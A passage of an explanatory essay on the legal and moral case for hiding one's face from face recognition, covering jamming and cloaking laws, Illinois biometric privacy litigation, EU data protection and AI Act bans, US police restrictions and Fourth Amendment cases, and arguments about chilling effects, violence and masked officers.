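Phones follow the same pattern. A marcher may put her phone in a signal-blocking bag, which cuts off only her, but she may not carry a jammer, which cuts off everybody nearby, including anyone trying to call an ambulance. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, fined a Florida commuter $48,000 for running a phone jammer in his car because he was annoyed by other drivers talking on their phones. The jammer also disrupted the radios of sheriff's deputies.

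Whether a device harms others explains more of the law than whether it is passive or active. Police also measure speed with lasers, and the federal jamming ban doesn't apply to laser jammers, because they emit light rather than radio waves. Only some states forbid them. In 2018 an English judge sentenced a driver to eight months in prison for perverting the course of justice by using a laser jammer on police speed cameras.

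Some people wear small lights meant to spoil a camera's picture of their face. The lights actively interfere with the camera, but they affect only pictures of the wearer, and no general law in the United States or England seems to forbid them. An umbrella held in front of a police camera emits nothing, but it blocks the camera's view of everyone behind it, and the person holding it could be charged with obstructing the police.

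Aiming a laser pointer at a camera is much riskier. It can ruin the sensor, which is criminal damage, and it can injure the eyes of anyone near the camera. Protesters in Hong Kong shone lasers at cameras and police lines in 2019, and police arrested a student for buying laser pointers, which they called offensive weapons. In the United States, aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft is a federal felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and a prosecutor might try to apply that law to a police drone.

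Breaking a camera or painting over its lens is a crime almost everywhere. In England, criminal damage can bring up to ten years in prison, and the damage need not be permanent. In a 1986 case, peace campaigners painted silhouettes on a pavement in paint that rain would eventually have washed away. The court still called it damage because the council had paid to clean it off, so washable paint on a lens would probably count too. Opponents of London's vehicle emissions charge have cut down or disabled hundreds of the plate-reading cameras that enforce it. A sincere belief that the cameras are wrong is no defence.

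### Cloaking one's own pictures, and selling the tools

People may generally alter their own photographs, as millions do every day with filters. A marcher who cloaks her profile picture has no duty to supply Clearview AI with a good likeness. But passport authorities forbid digitally altered photographs, and an applicant who knowingly submits one may commit an offence. If a professional took the picture, the person in it may also need the photographer's permission to change it.

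The hacking law is a more interesting risk, because cloaking is a form of poisoning, which Siva Kumar and colleagues thought probably illegal. Their example was someone who feeds bad data straight into another party's system. But the marcher posts a picture on her own page, and a company she has never dealt with copies it, so the company would struggle to show that she transmitted anything to its computers. A company suing under the Act also usually has to show losses of at least $5,000, and the cloak spoils only its ability to recognise her. Someone who sent the company thousands of cloaked pictures under other people's names would face a much greater legal risk.

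Selling tools for hiding is mostly legal. The clearest exceptions are products with hardly any lawful use, such as radio jammers and devices that obscure license plates, whose sale Florida bans. Scarves, make-up and patterned clothes have many lawful uses, so a seller would normally be responsible for a buyer's crime only if they knowingly helped with it. American courts also treat computer code as speech, which would make it hard for a state to ban publishing a cloaking program.

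Sellers face more legal risk from their own advertising. Consumer law forbids misleading claims, and "invisible to face recognition" is very hard to defend given the test results. Such claims can do harm, because some people who trust the cloak may share photographs they would never otherwise have posted. DoNotPay, an American company, offered a photo-cloaking service in 2021. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later made it pay $193,000 over its claims to provide a "robot lawyer". The complaint did not concern the cloaking service, but the same rule against unproven claims applies to that service.

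## When can people require that machines not recognise them?

A marcher would not need face paint or cloaked photographs if the camera operators had a legal duty not to run face recognition on her. Nobody has a right to this against every operator. Illinois gives people a strong right against companies, and European law gives them a right against companies and a weaker one against police. In most of the United States, police have no legal duty to refrain from running face recognition on people.

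### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry". Legislators reasoned that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The Act excludes photographs, but courts have generally treated a template computed from a photograph as a scan of face geometry.

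Before a company collects someone's template, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and she must sign a release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting templates, and delete hers when it no longer needs it or three years after her last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell her template or profit from it even if she agrees.

An employer with a fingerprint clock can easily have each worker sign a form, but a shop with a recognition camera at the door can't get signatures before scanning people, so in practice the Act forbids the camera. When Amazon launched a face recognition feature for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, all of which have biometric laws.

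Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue a company that violates their rights without showing that the violation harmed them. The leading case is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). A Six Flags amusement park scanned the thumb of Alexander Rosenbach, a 14-year-old on a school trip, for his season pass, and gave neither him nor his mother anything in writing. Six Flags argued that he could not sue because he had suffered no actual injury. The court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Act gives people the power to refuse consent and that a company takes that power away when it skips the required procedure. This matters for face recognition because people can rarely prove that a particular scan harmed them.

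The Act exempts several of the organisations a marcher is likely to worry about. It does not apply to state and local agencies, including police, or to banks covered by federal financial privacy law. It also exempts contractors "when working for" a state agency or local government. Some contractors had argued that holding one government contract exempted everything they did. *Government Contractors, Take Note* (Stiehl, Growley and Canter, 2026) reports that an Illinois appeals court rejected this argument in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services* and limited the exemption to work within the scope of the government contract. The contractor exemption mentions only state and local government, so a company that scans faces for a federal agency would need another defence.

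People who have never dealt with a company can be protected too. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends posted pictures of him, and Facebook's software computed a string of numbers from each face to check whether it belonged to a user. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024 that the Act protects non-users, but ruled against Zellmer because Facebook could not use those numbers to identify him. A passer-by might lose for the same reason if a shop's system checks their face against a list of known thieves and then discards the template.

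### One person, 200 scans

A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation of the Act and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if they are greater. Suppose an employer has no signed release from a worker but scans her face 200 times at a time clock and sends each scan to the same outside payroll company. The table shows the most she could recover at each rate.

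| Violation | Old rule, negligent | Old rule, reckless | Since August 2024, negligent | Since August 2024, reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scans | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 200 transmissions to one company | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The old rule, that a person had a new claim for every scan and every transmission of their fingerprint, comes from the Illinois Supreme Court's 4–3 decision in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the computer. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The majority replied that the statute was clear and that trial judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

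The dissenting justices argued that a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, because later scans give the company nothing it doesn't already have. This argument is persuasive for a fingerprint clock but much less so for a camera, because each time a camera recognises someone, its operator learns where she was and when. Under the 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, whether by clock or camera, so a shop that has unlawfully scanned a customer once risks no further damages by scanning her every week.

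In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied the amendment to lawsuits already pending when it passed. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the judges treated it as a change to the remedy because it left companies' duties unchanged. According to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, one plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, worth up to $7.5 million under the old rule. The law firm Thompson Coburn warned that Illinois's own appeals courts had not yet ruled on the question and could disagree.

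Companies rarely paid close to the old maximum. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times, and the judge awarded $228 million. The judge later threw out the award because damages are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. Under the new rule, a shop that negligently scanned 10,000 customers could still owe $10 million.

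### What companies have paid

Facebook used templates to suggest the names of people in photographs users uploaded. Illinois users sued in 2015, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement, which paid about 1.6 million people roughly $400 each. That November Facebook announced it would shut down the system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. The settlement was probably not the only reason, since regulators elsewhere were also pressing the company. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over a similar feature in Google Photos.

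Clearview AI, whose whole business is face recognition, told an Illinois court that computing face templates from public photographs was free speech. A judge rejected the argument in 2021, and in May 2022 Clearview settled with the ACLU and several groups, including one for survivors of sexual violence. The signed agreement, published by the ACLU, permanently bans Clearview from giving private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database, with some exceptions. The ACLU says the company also may not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years, until May 2027. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces from search results, but they have to send it a photograph to do so.

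A separate class action sought money for people across the country whose pictures Clearview had collected. By then the database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review, up from about three billion in 2021. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated for the class to receive the value of a 23% stake if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue from the date of final approval. A judge approved the deal in March 2025, when press reports valued the stake at about $52 million.

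The deal placed no new limits on Clearview's business, so the more successfully it sold searches of the victims' faces, the more they stood to receive.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* because of how the lawyers had divided the money. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying people through a stake or leaving the business unrestricted. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Every class representative who approved this lived in one of those four states. The judges accepted that differences between state laws might justify the split, but said that somebody had to bargain for the people who got least. The case has gone back to the trial court, so nobody has a right to payment under the 2025 deal.

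Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a face template for a commercial purpose, but only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, which also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. Both settlements are larger than any that Illinois users have won, but the money goes to the state, not to the people in the pictures, and any future case depends on the priorities of an elected attorney general. Since January 2026 the Texas law has also specified that an online picture of someone does not count as consent unless that person made it public.

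### Who holds the template?

Recent cases depend on whether the company has the face template, because more face recognition now runs on the customer's device. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by the people in them. Apple doesn't dispute that it got no written consent from Illinois users, but argues that it neither collects nor possesses the data. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, refused to end most of the class action, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). She held that Apple can control templates synced to its servers even if encryption prevents it from reading them. A trial would have to settle whether Apple also controls those that stay on the phone, and whether they can identify anyone.

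Samsung did better in a similar case. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. The distinction makes sense if templates never leave the phone, since the company then learns nothing about anyone. But it does little for the people in the pictures, who did not choose the phone and whom its owner can still identify.

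Amazon and Ring have asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over Ring's Familiar Faces doorbell feature, arguing that the plaintiffs have not shown that it processed their own faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). They also argue that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised. Visitors normally cannot find out what software a neighbour's doorbell runs, so if courts require proof of face processing at the start of a case, few visitors will be able to sue.

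### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in a national version, forbids organisations to process biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies. A template computed from a photograph of someone's face is biometric data, though the photograph itself is not. The main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers that posting a selfie does not make public the template that a stranger could compute from it.

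In Spain, the supermarket chain Mercadona used face recognition at the doors of some shops to identify people whom courts had banned from entering. The regulator fined it about €2.5 million in 2021, partly because the system scanned every customer to find a few. Mercadona, which had shops, staff and bank accounts in Spain, paid the fine.

Clearview has none of these in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France imposed another €5.2 million after Clearview failed to show that it had obeyed an order to delete French residents' data. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of them. The company says it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint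 against Clearview and its managers, because managers who travel to Europe are easier to reach than a company in New York.

Britain's data regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because it found that the company served only foreign law enforcement, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator and sent the case back. Regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers. Sweden's data regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 after officers used the service.

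Individuals can sue for compensation under the GDPR, but they must prove more than they would in Illinois. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the regulation alone is not enough and that a person must show some damage, however slight. Under that rule, Alexander Rosenbach would have had to show that the thumb scan caused him distress or some other harm.

### The AI Act's two bans

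Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines for companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Clearview built its database this way. Because the ban's wording covers the scraping system, it is less clear whether it also forbids searching a database that another company finished building years ago.

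The other ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation and for missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft, trespass or covering one's face.

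Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, and only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. In London, by contrast, a police officer approves the deployment, and the average watchlist has about 15,500 people. A list that long seems unlikely to satisfy the EU's requirement that police look only for specifically targeted people.

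However, the ban doesn't cover shops, which come under the GDPR, or national security agencies, which the Act exempts altogether. It also doesn't cover retrospective searches, which need approval by a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, unless police are identifying a suspect for the first time from evidence directly linked to the crime. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it, along with other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027. They left both face recognition bans unchanged.

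### American cities and states that restrict police

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own police from using face recognition. More than a dozen other places followed over the next two years, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Some governments have since loosened their bans. In 2021 Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using facial recognition, which amounted to a ban, but a year later it let them use it again for a list of purposes. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 so that police could search for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that a private network of cameras had been sending New Orleans officers live alerts about wanted people, which went well beyond the relaxed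 rules. The police chief had paused the alerts before the report.

Other cities kept their bans, but their police did not always stop using facial recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked police in neighbouring areas to run searches for them, much as a fire marshal ran the search in New York's Columbia case. Many of the bans let officers use a match that someone else gives them.

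State laws are harder for police to avoid because they cover every force in the state. Maine's 2021 law allows face recognition searches only in serious cases, and police must request them through the state's vehicle licensing bureau or the FBI. Montana has required a warrant for most searches since 2023 and forbids continuous face surveillance. None of these laws stops an immigration agent from scanning someone with Mobile Fortify, because states have little power to regulate federal officers' work.

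### What the Fourth Amendment says about watching

The Fourth Amendment normally requires police to get a warrant for a "search". The modern test for what counts as one comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth to record a gambler. The Supreme Court held that this was a search. It said that the Constitution does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", but may protect what he tries to keep private, even in a public place. Courts now ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable.

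A marcher who leaves her face bare has knowingly exposed it. If she covers it with a scarf, she could argue that she meant to keep it private, but an officer who photographs the scarf records only what she chose to show.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used it to follow a car to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. The justices added that they would consider round-the-clock "dragnet" surveillance if it ever arose.

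The issue arose with phones in *Carpenter*, a 2018 US Supreme Court case about location records. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records, with an average of 101 location points a day. The Court protected the records even though each point showed something a passer-by might have seen. It also said it was not casting doubt on conventional tools such as security cameras.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods of location data in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police got a "geofence" warrant that ordered Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the crime. They narrowed the list and received three users' names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The government argued that such a short period of data, which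 Chatrie had let Google collect, was not private.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that even brief tracking can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations, and that there is no minimum amount of information police must gather before the Fourth Amendment applies. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Court sent the question of whether this warrant was good enough back to the lower courts, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains, and they will have to consider whether police can show probable cause for a whole area.

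Police who want to know which phones were at a peaceful demonstration now need a valid warrant, and they would struggle to show probable cause against everybody there. A marcher therefore has less reason than before to leave her phone at home, although a warrant could still cover the phones on a street where somebody broke a window.

It is much less certain that *Chatrie* protects her face. Face recognition shares several features that worried the justices, since police can use it to look back in time, it covers everyone and it takes almost no effort. But the Court also relied on Google users treating their location history as a private journal, and on phones going with their owners into homes and doctors' surgeries. A street camera records only what happens in the street, and the government can cite the remark in *Carpenter* about security cameras.

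The best precedent for her is a 2021 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states. Baltimore's police had hired planes that photographed most of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person was only a dot, but police could follow the dots from place to place and compare them with street cameras and plate readers. The court held, 8–7, that looking through this record was a search. The same reasoning should apply even more easily if police used face recognition to reconstruct a person's week from hundreds of cameras, because the software attaches a name. It is harder to apply to a single match of one protest photograph. Most judges today would probably say that such a match isn't a search, though *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, since the Supreme Court has now refused to excuse tracking merely because it was brief.

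### Who may still watch

The table shows which watchers need permission to run face recognition on the marcher, assuming that they are not also getting a warrant.

| Watcher | In Illinois | Elsewhere in the United States | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop or other company | Needs her signature | Needs consent in Texas and some other states, but she usually can't sue | Needs explicit consent or a specific law |
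| Local police | Free, though Clearview may not serve them until May 2027 | Free unless a city or state law limits them | Live use only under the three exceptions; later searches only if strictly necessary |
| Federal or national security agents | Free | Free | Outside the AI Act |
| Company abroad that scrapes the web | Liable, if she can reach it | Mostly free | Liable, but may not pay |
| Stranger using a face search website | Liable in theory, because the Act covers individuals | Free | Exempt if the use is purely personal |

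These rules work best against companies with local premises and money to lose. Hiding remains the marcher's only real protection against most American police, federal agents, and strangers who want to identify her from a picture. The same is largely true in Britain, where the High Court has upheld London's live facial recognition policy and the EU's AI Act does not apply. In the EU, the law protects her well from live scanning by police, but not from a company like Clearview that ignores regulators.

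Even a person who has a claim can use it only if she finds out about the scan. Facebook's users could see names appear on their photographs, but people usually don't find out when an officer or a stranger runs a face search on them.

States that give her little legal protection from face recognition can also have stricter limits on covering her face. Illinois has no general mask ban, so in Chicago she can wear her scarf past a shop that is not allowed to scan her. Virginia's privacy law requires consent for biometric data, but it excludes data generated from photographs and video, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A Richmond shop could therefore lawfully compute a template from its video of her bare face, and she could be committing a felony if she wore the scarf to prevent this.

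## Is there a good case for a right to hide?

The law serves the woman in Richmond poorly, because a shop may scan her and a prosecutor may charge her for avoiding the scan. Virginia could improve her position by repealing the mask law, giving her scarf constitutional protection or forbidding the scan. The main arguments for letting people hide support different remedies, and some of them would protect her face paint better than her scarf.

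### Opacity and obscurity

Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, called for a "right to opacity for everyone" in *Poetics of Relation*, published in French in 1990. Writing about colonialism, he argued that Europeans would accept other peoples only if they could understand them, and that they did so by placing those peoples on a European scale. He noted that *comprendre*, the French for "understand", contains the verb for "take". He thought respect for difference was not enough, because people can still rank a difference once they have classified it. He also thought people could feel solidarity with strangers, and build things with them, without first understanding them.

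This is a good argument against software that sorts faces into kinds, such as systems that guess ethnicity or mood. Zach Blas, an American artist who draws on Glissant, made a shapeless pink mask in 2012 from the combined facial data of many gay men, in response to studies that claimed to link faces to sexual orientation. The argument applies less well to a watchlist. A police search that attaches a name to the marcher's photograph doesn't classify or explain her, although officers may do both once they have her file. Glissant also didn't specify who has which duties to whom. He wanted people to accept opacity in others, which is closer to a duty on the camera's operator than to a permission for the marcher to cover up. He meant opacity for everyone, so a Klansman in a hood could invoke it too unless some other principle excludes him.

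Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, make a more practical argument. They call information obscure when it is hard to find or understand, and point out that such information is fairly safe even if nobody has locked it away. A face in a crowd used to be obscure because, although hundreds of people saw it, any of them would have had a lot of trouble finding out whose it was. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled arrest record even where the separate entries were public in local courthouses.

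Face recognition removes most of the trouble of identifying a stranger. A marcher shows her face to people who can't name her, so showing it doesn't mean she has given up her privacy interest in it. Hartzog and Selinger concluded in 2018 that governments should ban the technology outright, and they don't think asking people for consent would make it acceptable.

Their argument justifies the scarf only indirectly, as a way to restore the effort that identifying someone took before software removed it. Before face recognition, a witness could pick the marcher out, and detectives could show her photograph to the neighbours. Face paint that defeats software but leaves her recognisable to people who know her roughly restores that situation. A balaclava gives her more anonymity than a bare face in a crowd ever did, so she would need a further reason to wear one.

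Obscurity can also disappear gradually. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog et al., 2024) argues that the law overlooks intrusions too small to matter on their own, and that people get used to each one in a "surveillance spiral". The Court of Appeal overlooked such intrusions in *Bridges* when it refused to add up the negligible effects on everyone who had walked past the cameras.

### Obfuscation and dissent

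In their 2015 book *Obfuscation*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend people who mislead the systems that watch them, on the grounds that people often can't refuse to hand over data and don't know what the collector will do with it. *Privacy's Trust Gap* (Richards and Hartzog 2020) quotes their complaint that companies and governments gather data "for purposes we may not understand". Nissenbaum had already helped create TrackMeNot, a browser add-on that hides a user's real searches among made-up ones.

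Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge that obfuscation can be dishonest, waste other people's resources and spoil data that somebody needs. They argue that whether it is justified depends on its purpose and on whether a milder method would have worked. By that standard, a pattern that stops a camera from recognising a marcher is easy to defend, since she has no other way to refuse the scan if cameras line her route. Clothes that feed false number plates to a plate reader are harder to defend, because police might go looking for a driver whose number happens to match.

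This gives the marcher a moral excuse for deceiving the machine. It doesn't oblige the operator to switch the machine off, or a legislature to tolerate what she does. Richards and Hartzog call obfuscation a "weapon of the weak" and also think its promise is romantic.

Scott Skinner-Thompson, an American law professor, makes the only one of these arguments that connects directly to constitutional law. Earlier writers had defended privacy in public because it helps people do something else, such as join a group. In *Performative Privacy*, Skinner-Thompson argues that many attempts to maintain privacy in public are themselves "expressive resistance" to surveillance. In a 2021 BTLJ interview, *Privacy at the Margins with Professor Scott Skinner-Thompson*, he explains that most people now surrender their privacy, so anyone who guards it departs from a norm. He argues that the First Amendment should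 protect this departure because the state treats it as a statement and singles it out for regulation.

He is particularly concerned with people for whom visibility is dangerous. In *Agonistic Privacy & Equitable Democracy* (2021), he argues that control over their own visibility lets members of marginalised groups take part safely in public life, which makes the public more varied. His LPE Project essay *Privacy's Democratic Pushback* describes such "privacy performances" as a way to take part in public life while being protected from violence.

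The difficulty is that courts ask whether onlookers would probably understand the message. Skinner-Thompson's reply is strongest directly under a police camera, where even a plain scarf conveys a message, and weakest on an ordinary street. It also leaves out some people with excellent reasons to hide. A woman avoiding a violent former husband, for example, wants nobody to notice her, so her scarf is not a public act of dissent. Even if a judge accepts that the marcher's scarf is expression, the state can still argue that it needs the ban to catch vandals.

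### Does surveillance keep people away?

The case for hiding is stronger if people stay at home because cameras might recognise them. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed about 1,100 Londoners for a 2019 report. More than half accepted police use of live face recognition, but 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to staying away, and some of them would probably go anyway.

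Other researchers have measured what people do. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism between January 2012 and August 2014. Views dropped abruptly, by a fifth or more, after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Reading the articles remained lawful, so this looks like a true chilling effect. The effect on protesters may be smaller, because a cause is harder to give up than an encyclopaedia article and protesters may be less easily frightened than Wikipedia readers.

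Interviews provide more direct evidence about protest. In a 2008 article, Amory Starr and colleagues drew on interviews with members of 71 American activist groups, many of which police had watched or infiltrated. Activists described losing members and allies, and spending time on security that they would have spent on campaigning. Fussey and Murray, who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials, later worked with colleagues on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where people described censoring themselves and avoiding meetings. Such interviews show how surveillance deters people, but not how common this is. Researchers usually find activists through their groups, so they are likely to miss people who dropped out altogether.

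The best evidence on face recognition itself comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, because people protest more on fine days. Fine weather increased unrest by less in places that had bought more of the technology.

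The design relies on the weather because officials can't control it. Without it, a fall in protests after a purchase might only mean that the unrest had already subsided. Even so, the result could reflect police arresting organisers as much as other people being afraid to protest, and a Chinese protester risks far more than a British one. For both reasons, the result doesn't show how many people an announced camera would keep away from a march in London.

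Threats can also backfire. Hungary's government threatened to identify and fine people who attended Budapest Pride in 2025, but more than 100,000 came. The threat probably deterred some people and provoked others, so the turnout reflects only the net effect.

These studies don't measure whether a right to wear a mask would bring the deterred people back. The Metropolitan Police announce their deployments, so a researcher could compare turnout at similar marches with and without cameras and ask people who stayed away why they did. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that recognition deters some lawful protest, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

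### Violence

Opponents of a right to hide argue that masks help violent people escape responsibility. There is some evidence that anonymity also makes people behave worse. The psychologist Andrew Silke examined 500 violent attacks in Northern Ireland in the 1990s. Disguised attackers carried out 206 of them, and they injured people more seriously, attacked more people at the scene and did more vandalism. But somebody planning a worse attack has more reason to bring a mask, so the mask may not have caused the difference.

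An American experiment avoids that problem, although the crime was small. On Halloween night, Ed Diener and colleagues watched more than 1,300 children who called at houses in Seattle. A woman asked some of the children for their names and addresses, told each child to take one sweet, and then left the room. About 8% of children who were alone and had given their names took more than their share, compared with 57% of those who were in groups and had given no names. Being in a group and being anonymous each made a large difference by itself, and theft was most common when the two were combined.

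This gives some support to a mask ban, since people in a masked crowd are both anonymous and in a group. It also supports cameras that can identify people by name. But if people behave differently when somebody can name them, both measures may discourage them from voicing unpopular opinions as well as from stealing sweets.

Governments have offered much weaker evidence that mask bans themselves reduce violence. Modesto could not show that its ban had made any difference. Hong Kong's ban took effect in October 2019 and police arrested hundreds of people under it, yet the worst clashes, at two universities, came that November. The violence was already growing, so this doesn't prove the ban failed. Arrest figures are a poor guide too, because a new offence produces arrests, as it did in Bristol, whether or not anyone is safer. A proper test would compare protests in places that changed their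 laws with those in similar places that didn't. American states have repealed and revived mask laws at different times since 2020, so researchers could try this comparison there.

The best reply to the argument from violence is to pass a narrow law like New York's, which punishes only people who wear masks to get away with crimes. Some vandals will still escape, and defenders of a right to hide should admit this. Criminal law already accepts that some guilty people will escape, for example by letting suspects stay silent.

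### Intimidation

A covered face can frighten people even if the wearer does nothing. The Klan relied on this, and residents who met two hundred people in balaclavas at Portsmouth harbour would not have been reassured to learn that some wore them out of worry about cameras. A general right to hide would protect some gatherings that make other people afraid to leave their homes, and those people also have a claim to use the street.

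One answer is that fear depends on the setting. Millions of people wore masks in shops during the pandemic without causing much alarm. A law can take the setting into account, as Georgia's Supreme Court did when it required that the wearer have reason to know others would fear intimidation. Under that rule, police officers must judge how a crowd affects bystanders, and they may find some causes more frightening than others. The rule is still better than a ban that treats a cancer patient and a hooded gang alike. Face paint and patterned caps hardly raise this problem, since passers-by can still recognise the wearer.

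### A contest the watched may lose

Trying to evade the software starts a technical contest in which its operator has most of the advantages, as the failures of face paint and image cloaking suggest.

Brunton and Nissenbaum's partial answer is that delaying surveillance or making it harder can be worthwhile even if the method eventually fails. A legal right to hide also doesn't depend on whether hiding works, just as people have a right to whisper even though microphones keep improving. But a right that encourages people to trust a useless cap could leave them worse off than having no right.

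A related objection is that a right to hide burdens the people being watched. They have to learn how the cameras operate, buy a scarf, wear it in hot weather and explain themselves to police. This burden falls more heavily on some people than others. A deaf marcher who lip-reads needs her friends to show their faces, and a black teenager who pulls up his hood is likely to get more attention from officers than a white pensioner who does the same. A government could also use the right as an excuse, by telling anyone who objects to a scan that she was free to cover up.

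This is a convincing reason to want more than a right to hide, but a poor reason to deny that right, because a duty not to run recognition protects people only if operators obey it. Some, such as Clearview AI in Europe, don't. To the extent that the marcher's scarf works, it protects her without her having to find out who was watching or take them to court.

### Masked officers and state bans

American immigration agents often cover their faces too, and they give much the same reason as the marcher. According to NC Criminal Law's *Federal Court Enjoins California's Law* (2026), supporters say masks stop people from identifying and harassing agents, while opponents say they frighten the public and make misconduct harder to punish. ICE permits masks but doesn't require them.

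The danger to agents is real but hard to measure. According to Lavender, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, claimed that assaults on agents had risen by 1,000%. A Fox News journalist who reviewed the department's data reported 79 assaults in the first half of 2025, up from 10 in the same months of 2024. Immigration enforcement had also grown sharply, and the assaults officials reported included a person linking arms with a man agents wanted to detain. The government has published nothing that links assaults to doxxing (publishing someone's home address or other personal details). Some websites do name agents, and some of their founders say they started them because the agents were masked.

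By May 2026, legislators in at least 33 states had proposed or passed bans on masked police. The federal government sued several states, and the courts have mostly sided with it.

In the first case, Judge Christina Snyder blocked California's mask ban for federal agents in February because it exempted state officers, such as the highway patrol. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Blocks California Ban on Masked Federal Law Enforcement* (2026) reproduces much of her ruling. She rejected the argument that agents need masks for safety, writing that judges and celebrities also face harassment and that the people who commit it are to blame. She thought that masked and unidentifiable people, including officers, were more likely to "heighten the sense of insecurity for all". Supporters of mask bans for protesters could also cite that remark.

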